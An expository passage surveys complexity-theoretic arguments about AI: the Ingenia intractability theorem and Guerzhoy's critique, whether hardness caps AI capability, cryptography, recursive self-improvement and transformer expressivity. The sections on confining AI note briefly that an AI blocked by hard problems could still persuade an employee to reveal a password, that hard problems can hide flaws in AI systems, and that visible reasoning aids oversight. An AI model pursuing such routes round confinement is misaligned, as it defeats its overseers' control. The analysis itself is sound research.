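In case 1, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance by ε(n). If δ(n) is 1/n, the probability that 10n runs all fail is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. If ε(n) is 1/10,000, ten billion fresh samples are more than enough to distinguish such a program from one that guesses at random. In case 2, no program that M is allowed to produce has a noticeable advantage, so none will pass this test. The whole procedure takes polynomial time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

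Most specialists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem is conditional. The reduction also requires K to equal k, so it does not rule out a method that is allowed to produce a program much longer than the shortest perfect one. Allowing longer answers sometimes makes learning easier, as it did for three-term DNF formulas. But the cryptographic results in the previous section do not depend on this length restriction.

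### From the theorem to existing AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI developers cannot have solved the problem, because they can only use procedures that finish in a feasible time. They argue that the resulting systems, however impressive they look, must deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, and that rigorous tests will reveal this. They call these systems "decoys" and warn cognitive scientists against treating them as models of the mind.

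The paper applies the same conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also has to work in an unlimited range of situations. Dividing the work would not help either. If engineers could feasibly build and combine the parts, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to exclude. Anyone who claims that the search for AGI is bound to succeed in practice must have a tractable procedure for it, and the paper concludes that there is none.

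### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument uses D for two different things. D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those other distributions, in which case it wouldn't help with Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

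The appendix to the original paper requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficient rule from examples. Researchers have known since the 1980s that this is infeasible under standard assumptions.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to something other than human behaviour. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and "prove" that nobody can feasibly learn to classify them. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. That network handled images of one size, while the theorem is about what happens as n grows, so this example may not contradict the theorem. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this problem. Learning to tell whether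 an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, is easy for images of any size, but the same argument would imply that it is intractable.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula might have only two terms per clause, and a polynomial-time program can solve all such formulas.

The concessions to the engineer make the problem easier in several ways, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, so the result doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. If D is human behaviour, the low pass mark is even evidence against the theorem's conclusion. In the example with 1,024 behaviours, a program that always answers "I don't know" would pass if that is a human-like response in just 1% of situations.

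*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (2010) proves an older theorem of a similar form. In the paper, learning to create means learning from examples to produce new samples from a distribution, such as music in the style of Beethoven or John Lennon. The theorem says that if PAC learning is infeasible for efficiently samplable input distributions, then so is learning to create. It applies to methods that must work for a whole class of distributions, so it does not imply that Beethoven's style in particular is hard to learn.

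### Obstacles to a repair

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy leaves open whether someone could prove a similar theorem about human behaviour itself, but he sees three obstacles.

Such a proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves depend on the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, the original paper and a social media post by van Rooij both suggest that limiting D to distributions a polynomial-time program can sample is important. But this limit excludes very little. It allows distributions of gibberish, and ones in which every "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function.

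A repair might instead focus on one part of human behaviour, which would have to be both unlearnable and interesting. People can carry out algorithms, for example, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn them from inputs and outputs alone. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for this, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. If the data leave out something essential, other humans may fail too. Neither an AI nor another human could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key as long as the message and used only once). People may also only carry out algorithms that are close to known ones, in which case the training data might contain code for them.

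The third obstacle is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems show that learners need it. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight possible inputs. There are four ways to label the other two, and all four fit the data. Averaged over the four, every method of guessing gets half of the new labels right. For inputs of any length, no learner does better than chance on inputs it has not seen, averaged over all possible labelings.

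The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out machine learning in general, because almost all of the labelings they average over have no pattern. For inputs of 100 bits there are 2^(2^100) labelings, and programs of at most 10,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^10,001 of them. A learner that considers only those programs escapes the theorems and, by the sample bound in the previous section, needs only a modest number of examples. The remaining difficulty is the time it takes to find the right program, which the Ingenia theorem addresses.

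A narrower bias can make that search feasible. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, are easy to train on natural images because their design suits the images' structure. Nobody knows whether any bias would do the same for human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find one. But a proof of intractability would have to show that none exists. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem. According to its summary, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical learning methods do make such assumptions.

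### Predictions and evolution

In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments about language models, Guerzhoy treats the Ingenia theorem as a typical claim about learnability, though unusual in having a proof that others can check. Most of the other arguments he discusses are informal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought requires solving the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out what a change leaves unaffected. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim that human-level language may be intractable. He reads the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a claim about uncomputability, at least when made directly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks cannot reason with symbols, which could be a claim about either representation or tractability.

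Some of these claims can be refuted without mathematics, by testing models. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted in 2020 that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and that probably no model trained only on text could. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about learnability and notes that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums.

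Guerzhoy also makes a more general argument against claims of intractability, based on evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. (The unlikely event might still have happened somewhere, and only a planet where it did would have anyone to discuss it.) He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

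A third possibility follows from his own objection to the Ingenia theorem. A problem can be NP-hard in general while the instance that matters is easy, so evolution could have produced language users without needing luck, even if P ≠ NP.

The argument from evolution is also a poor answer to claims about learning from data. Evolution did not have to match an existing record of behaviour. It produced some kind of language user, whose behaviour then became the standard for what counts as human-like. Similarly, choosing a cryptographic key is easy, but recovering someone else's key from examples is hard. Evolution is evidence against the paper's broadest claim, that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means, but it doesn't show that a program could learn human behaviour from recordings of it. It also doesn't show that engineers could feasibly repeat the process, which took billions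 of years.

Children are a closer comparison, because they learn to talk and act like the people around them from a limited amount of experience. They start with whatever structure evolution gave their brains, so their success suggests that human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive bias. It does not show what that bias is or how hard it would be for engineers to find.

Neither side has settled whether a machine can feasibly learn human-level behaviour from data. The Ingenia theorem doesn't show that such learning is intractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is tractable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that it is possible.

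## Do hardness results cap how capable an AI can become?

Some writers argue that complexity theory would stop an AI with human-level abilities from becoming much more capable, because a problem that is intractable for people is intractable for every machine. The theorems they rely on are sound, but the argument also depends on assumptions about which problems matter and how much a small advantage is worth.

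### The argument from hardness

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. Slightly shortened, it goes as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals can.
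4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference, even in the long run.

If all five are true, an AI that surpassed people would change very little.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction author and technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that machines designing better machines would set off a runaway increase in intelligence, because few interesting problems scale linearly. He draws an analogy to chemistry, where even the fastest and crudest methods for simulating a molecule take a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of its size. If designing a mind of intelligence N also takes work proportional to N², then doubling the work produces only √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it, doing twice the team's work, would face this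 limit.

In the original post, Naam concluded that this AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, since 1.41 is about 70% of 2. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself. In Naam's updated post, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, and the next one is 19% more intelligent than that successor. The gains keep shrinking, and the whole series only doubles the AI's intelligence.

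The updated figures follow if every designer has the same amount of time and starts from scratch. With the human team at level 1,

new level = 2 × √(designer's level)

and the levels run 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on towards 4. But researchers usually build on earlier work. If each designer's work adds to everything done before, the same N² rule gives levels of 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6, which go on rising by nearly 2 a round with no ceiling. That is still no explosion, but the ceiling came from the fresh starts and not from the N² rule.

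In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues more broadly that people who fear superintelligence credit it with godlike powers of computation that no entity can have. He says natural problems are so often intractable that they would limit any AI, as they limit people. Engineers could also constrain an AI deliberately, as cryptographers constrain attackers by forcing them to solve a hard problem.

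Another version of the argument, based on computability, treats minds as systems that keep changing as they interact with the world. It places human-level intelligence no higher than Σ2 in the arithmetical hierarchy. Some problems in Σ2 require more time than any computable function allows, so by this reasoning even exponentially growing computing power would never get past them to superintelligence. This version equates superintelligence with the ability to solve problems at a higher level of uncomputability. But a machine could be far better than people at medicine, engineering and war without solving any uncomputable problem, and nobody has shown that people can solve one.

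### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and 85,900 cities have more than 10^386,000 possible tours. Researchers have nevertheless found a tour for one problem of that size and proved that it is the shortest. Gwern also cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

We can tell how close a tour is to the shortest one without knowing the shortest, because some lower bounds are easy to calculate. Every tour enters and leaves each city, so its length is at least half the sum, over all cities, of the distances to the two nearest neighbours. Linear programming gives much tighter bounds. If a lower bound equals the length of a known tour, that tour is optimal.

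Satisfiability solvers have had similar success. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into formulas. One of the problems had 5,185 state variables and nearly a million possible actions. The formula for a plan with 20 time steps had about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds. Such a solver guesses the value of a variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction, though in this case it never had to back up.

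The same method can fail on much smaller formulas. One example is a formula encoding the claim that 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes with no two sharing a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the style of reasoning these solvers use, the number of steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can also count refutes them easily, because there are more pigeons than holes. Haken's theorem limits one method, and a more intelligent agent might notice that another is available.

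Protein folding was among Naam's examples of problems that stay hard despite enormous growth in computing power. In simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. But in 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from shapes that biologists had measured and from comparisons between related proteins. Natural proteins are also easier than arbitrary chains, because proteins that don't fold quickly and reliably are of little use to a cell and evolution has tended to eliminate them.

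This undermines the assumption that useful tasks can be solved only at small sizes, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern exact answers on the worst inputs.

### How much a small advantage is worth

Better agents are most likely to be limited to slightly larger problems when they all use the same exponential algorithm, because faster hardware then adds little to the input length they can handle. A better algorithm can add much more. For satisfiability with three terms per clause, the best known methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables in the worst case. In the time it takes to try every assignment for 100 variables, such a method could handle about 258.

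Chess shows that even a small gain in problem size can matter. The game is EXP-complete on an n × n board, and nobody has solved it on the ordinary board. A position offers about 35 legal moves, and with good pruning, each further move by either side multiplies the search by about six at best. A machine a thousand times faster than its rival therefore looks only about four moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves. That gain is modest, as the argument implies, but it can decide a match.

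Gwern illustrates the point with Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure strength. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and in 2016 the best program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358. The program's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

Without draws, it would win 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people. Gwern points out that Myhrvold refuted himself in the same passage by giving chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements.

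Outside games, small advantages can also compound. A fund that earns 8% a year instead of 7% is 59% larger after fifty years. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet only people have remade the planet. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, as long as they had better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution.

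Gwern's reply defeats the general argument, but extra intelligence may still help little with particular tasks. No amount of it improves on perfect play at noughts and crosses. In weather forecasting, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about twenty days, and the real gain is smaller because errors at small scales grow faster. Whether extra intelligence is useful depends on the task and can't be inferred from the task's complexity class.

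### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a natural place to look for a limit on AI capability, since finding a proof of limited length is the NP problem that Gödel described to von Neumann. The research organisation Epoch AI has tested language models on 68 conjectures related to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were open in August 2026, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. The models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step.

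According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours per problem. Four other models solved none. Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers, so the open problems were much harder for it. Spending more helped only a little. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five but cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

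These figures fit the idea that difficulty rises steeply, but the apparent limit soon rose. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The original score also understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. An 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

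Neither result tests P ≠ NP, since 68 fixed problems are not a family of growing size, but both show how hard it is to infer a ceiling from the failures of current systems. Solutions to NP problems are also easy to check, so a machine can practise on them without a human to mark its answers. This makes some of the problems the argument treats as barriers well suited to machine learning. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), expects superhuman performance in formal mathematics and parts of programming because answers there are easy to check, and thinks it has already begun.

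### What it takes to make a problem hard for everyone

The best candidates for problems that no agent can solve in practice are those that people have designed to be hard. A code with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. But no theorem rules out a faster attack, so the code's security depends on an assumption about average-case hardness.

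NP-hardness is not enough to make a code secure, as one of the earliest public-key codes showed. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on the subset-sum problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete in general, but it is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 15. It can then be solved by starting from the largest number and taking every number that still fits in the remaining total.

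The owner of the code disguises such a list by multiplying each number by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 31, then publishes the resulting numbers, 20, 30, 8 and 26. To send the message 1011, someone adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and sends the total, 54. The owner multiplies 54 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and takes the remainder after division by 31, which is 24. Using the easy list, the owner finds that 24 = 15 + 7 + 2, so the message was 1011. An eavesdropper apparently has to solve the subset-sum problem for the published list.

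In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method that breaks this code. Subset sum is still NP-complete, but the disguised lists are a special kind, and the instances they produce turned out to be easy. A cryptographer needs a way to generate instances that are almost always hard, together with secret solutions for the intended recipients.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which kinds of computational hardness exist. He illustrated them with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. The teacher needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the teacher can show to the class.

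| World | What is true there | What it would mean for a very capable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, with a practical algorithm | It could find short proofs, fit short rules to data and break almost any code |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but nobody can efficiently generate hard instances | Much the same, except on rare inputs |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | It would fail at many tasks, yet codes would give no protection against it |
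| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key codes do not | It could not break codes whose users already share a secret key, or forge digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key codes exist | It could not read messages even between people who have never met |

In Pessiland, the teacher can set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but the teacher can't solve it either. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, he can choose the answer first and build the problem around it. In Cryptomania, he could also agree on the answer with another pupil by talking aloud in front of Gauss, who couldn't work it out from what he heard.

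Most specialists believe that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out any of the other four worlds. The Pebblebed essay describes complexity theory as strong enough to support boxes that no intelligence can escape. The theory of reductions is that strong, but the claim that a particular code is secure rests on the fact that people have so far failed to break it. A much better mathematician than any human might break it, and the essay proposes relying on such codes against that kind of opponent.

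In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the hard problems that protect secrets from an AI also limit what anyone can learn from data, and they can help someone hide a flaw inside an AI system.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would relax some of these limits. It could use Shor's algorithm to break RSA and most other public-key codes in use at the start of the 2020s. The best general quantum attack on secret-key codes is Lov Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. It would reduce the search for a 128-bit key from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. Doubling the length of the key would bring the search back to about 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

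Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidates cannot search N of them in substantially fewer than √N tests. A fast quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem would have to exploit the problem's structure, and most specialists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Quantum computers should be much better than ordinary ones at simulating molecules, so the limit in Naam's chemistry example may be one of the first to be overcome.

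The United States adopted standards in 2024 to replace the vulnerable codes, based mainly on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking a typical lattice code means solving a large system of linear equations, each containing a small error. No fast quantum algorithm is known for this problem, which resembles learning parity from noisy labels.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that one of ten new mathematical results from Astra bears on lattice cryptography. None of the ten had been peer reviewed, and such a result need not weaken any code in use. But AI systems are now contributing to the mathematics these codes depend on.

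### Ways round the hard problem

An attacker can usually read a secret message without breaking the encryption. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, largely from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. They include intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapping cables between data centres, stealing keys, planting weaknesses in security software and exploiting bugs before anyone else notices them. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

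Hard problems are a limited means of confining an AI, because a hardness result covers every way of solving one stated problem but not other ways of reaching the same goal. Reading a file without its key can be a hard problem if the encryption is good and the key is stored safely. No such result covers gaining control of a company's computers, because there are countless ways to do it and an attacker needs only one that is easy. For example, an AI that cannot factor a 600-digit number may still be able to persuade an employee to type in the password.

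Cryptography can still help secure a system, although the system is only as secure as its weakest part. Encrypting a dangerous file removes some of the ways to obtain it, and a digital signature can stop an AI from passing off its own instructions as its owner's.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Complexity theory sets some limits on where this can lead. No sequence of improvements will produce a program that solves n × n chess in polynomial time. Software can also get only so much faster at any problem whose answers are easy to check, because of a method Levin published in 1973.

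Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program p about 2^(−|p|) of the available time, and checks every answer. If the best program for the problem is |p| bits long and takes t steps, Levin's method takes about 2^|p| × t steps, plus checking time. Any program a self-improving machine finds can therefore beat this method by at most a constant factor. But for a program of only 1,000 bits, that constant is about 10³⁰¹. All past and possible future AI progress on such problems falls within this constant factor, which complexity theorists normally ignore.

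The question of an explosion turns on rates of improvement, for which researchers have borrowed models from economics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the equation

rate of change of A = k × A^r

where A measures the AI's capability. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is above 1, A heads for infinity at a finite date. In one common version, A is the efficiency of AI software that does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and

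r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how well extra researchers add to one another's work, and is at most 1, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and there is no explosion.

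No theorem gives the values of λ and β for AI research. Complexity theory offers a hint about λ, since some problems in P probably can't be sped up much by dividing the work among many processors. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of researchers can make it more than ten times faster. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with AI agents working in parallel and finds that more agents solve many problems faster but that the gains diminish very quickly on harder problems, though he has less data than he would like.

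*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies another obstacle to infinite growth, the time each round of improvement takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality someone or something has to design, train and test each new system. If that never takes less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Growth may still be faster than exponential, but A can't become infinite in finite time.

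Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by 1.8 each year. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so Naam's assumption that designing a mind takes N² work is undefined until someone specifies what N measures. Adams is right that "intelligence" has no technical definition, which also means nobody can prove that increasing it is hard.

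Naam's more recent case against an explosion relies on measurements. He estimates that the current feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. OpenAI reports that even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models completed only 86% without human help. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

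Newer evidence suggests that AI research is already speeding up. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports on a study of the rival company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Critics object that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

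A doubling of speed does not show whether r is above 1, and measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will keep accelerating. But the danger does not depend on an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, each year would still bring what used to be a decade of progress, and people would have a tenth of the time to respond to it.

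## What can a language model compute without writing out its steps?

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to machines of any design. Almost all language models also have a narrower limit because they are transformers, which carry out a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each piece of text. Some writers conclude that agents built on language models are bound to fail at complex tasks. Others see a safety benefit, because long reasoning has to pass through the text, where people can read it.

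### One pass through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. The model repeats this calculation, called a forward pass, for every new token, with its own output added to the input.

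Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but not sequential steps. A model with 60 layers goes through 60 layers to produce the next token, whether the prompt is a sentence or a novel.

Theorists compare a transformer's forward pass with circuits of fixed depth, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates. A circuit of fixed depth can imitate each layer of a transformer, and the number of layers is fixed, so a circuit of fixed depth can imitate the whole pass.

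Whether the circuit needs majority gates depends on numerical precision (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). If the number of bits in each number grows like the logarithm of the input length n (about 20 bits for a million tokens), a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. The majority gates compute averages over many positions. If the number of bits stays fixed as inputs grow, a transformer can no longer give n positions equal weight, because 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the bound drops to AC0. Neither bound would hold with unlimited precision, but no real machine has that.

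Other assumptions about the model can matter even more. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design with fixed precision and without the usual signals that mark each token's position. Such a transformer can tell whether an input has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. Writing out further tokens doesn't help, because any output that never stops eventually repeats itself. Most language models receive position information, so this result does not describe them.

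### Tasks believed to need more depth

Suppose a prompt lists the connections in a network in random order, such as "29–54, 15–2, 47–9", and asks whether a path links two points. A person would follow the connections one at a time. Or suppose the prompt gives a long list of shuffles of five cups and asks where the first cup ends up. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting how often each occurs isn't enough.

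Most specialists believe that neither task is in TC0. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the cup problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Connectivity is complete for L, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n. If TC0 contained either task, it would contain the whole corresponding class. But nobody has proved that either task is outside TC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it isn't even known whether TC0 equals P.

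The conjecture also implies little about prompts of realistic length. Combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only 20 rounds for a million shuffles. If a transformer needed two layers for each round, 40 layers would be enough. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so it does not show that a 60-layer model must fail on any prompt that fits in its memory. P-complete problems, such as planning in a Markov decision process, are probably a more serious obstacle, because most specialists think no method solves them in so few rounds.

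### Written steps as extra computation

Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can influence the first layer of that pass. A model with 60 layers that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought can run a calculation through as many as 60,000 layers in sequence.

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing a chain of tokens. Each token records one step of the machine, including its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. For example, suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes "a" and moves right,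 writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. The head is now at 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It was last there at the second step, so the symbol under it is "b".

How much a transformer gains from writing out its steps depends on how many tokens it writes. With about log n tokens, where n is the length of the input, it still can't solve problems outside TC0. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, and with no limit it can simulate any Turing machine. The proof for P uses an idealised form of attention that considers only the positions with the highest relevance score and averages any ties. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also simulate any Turing machine.

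Writing one token at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for other ways to add computation. One is padding the prompt with blank tokens, which the model can process all at once. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with polynomially many blank tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. These problems can be written as logical formulas about positions in the input, and in the proof each blank token handles one way of assigning positions to the formula's variables. A formula with two variables and an input of 1,000 tokens would need a million blanks.

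With a polynomial number of blank tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If it instead writes out a polynomial number of chain-of-thought tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. Both kinds of token provide extra space for computation, but only written tokens carry results back to the first layer.

Looping also adds sequential steps, by running the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with padding and about (log n)^d loops, transformers solve exactly the problems in TCd, the class defined like TC0 but with circuits whose depth grows like (log n)^d. A number of loops proportional to log n is enough to solve graph connectivity. Their proofs use idealised attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the usual kind. It also finds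 that making a padded transformer wider does not enlarge the class of problems it can solve, but that numerical precision and the number of sequential layers do affect that class.

| What the transformer may use | Problems it can solve, if precision grows like log n |
| --- | --- |
| A single pass | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC0 |
| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
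| Blank tokens and about (log n)^d loops | Exactly TCd |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |
| Unlimited written tokens | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

### How long the chain must be

Many short chains cannot always replace one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the task of finding which of two points is connected to a starting point in a network with two separate parts. If TC0 does not contain L, a single chain of polynomial length can solve every such problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does barely better than chance.

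One way to estimate the length needed is to treat each step in the chain as looking up one point's neighbours. If the network is two paths of length 20, a search that follows the path from the starting point needs at most 19 look-ups. With nine look-ups, no strategy does better than guessing, because they reveal at most 18 connections, which leaves a gap in each path and no way to tell which pieces belong together.

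The difference is larger when the route has forks. Suppose it has 1,000 in a row, each offering a short branch and one twice as long, and the search can't tell them apart in advance. A single search almost always succeeds if it can make 2.4 times as many look-ups as the shortest route requires. With 1.2 times as many, its advantage over guessing is at most about one in 10¹³, so a vote would need an astronomical number of searches. These bounds apply to transformers only if a written step can do no more than a look-up. Mirtaheri and colleagues give heuristic arguments for this, but no proof. Their experiments fit the prediction. In both a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, there was a range of lengths in which many more chains were needed to make up for each being slightly shorter.

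Kolaitis and Sengupta also point to lower bounds by Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) on how long a chain of thought must be to solve several natural algorithmic problems. These bounds hold for transformers with hard attention, an idealised form of attention.

### The argument that agents must fail

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a language model cannot correctly carry out a task that requires more computation than one of its passes. They estimate that a pass takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems require more than this. They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that take n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, and that agents can't reliably check one another's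 work on these tasks. The paper attracted attention after *Wired* covered it. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore noted that it had not been peer reviewed.

The time hierarchy theorem proves that hard problems exist, but not that the paper's examples are among them. One example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method, or a million for n = 100. But a prompt containing both matrices has a length N of at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is at least 400 million, far more than the task needs.

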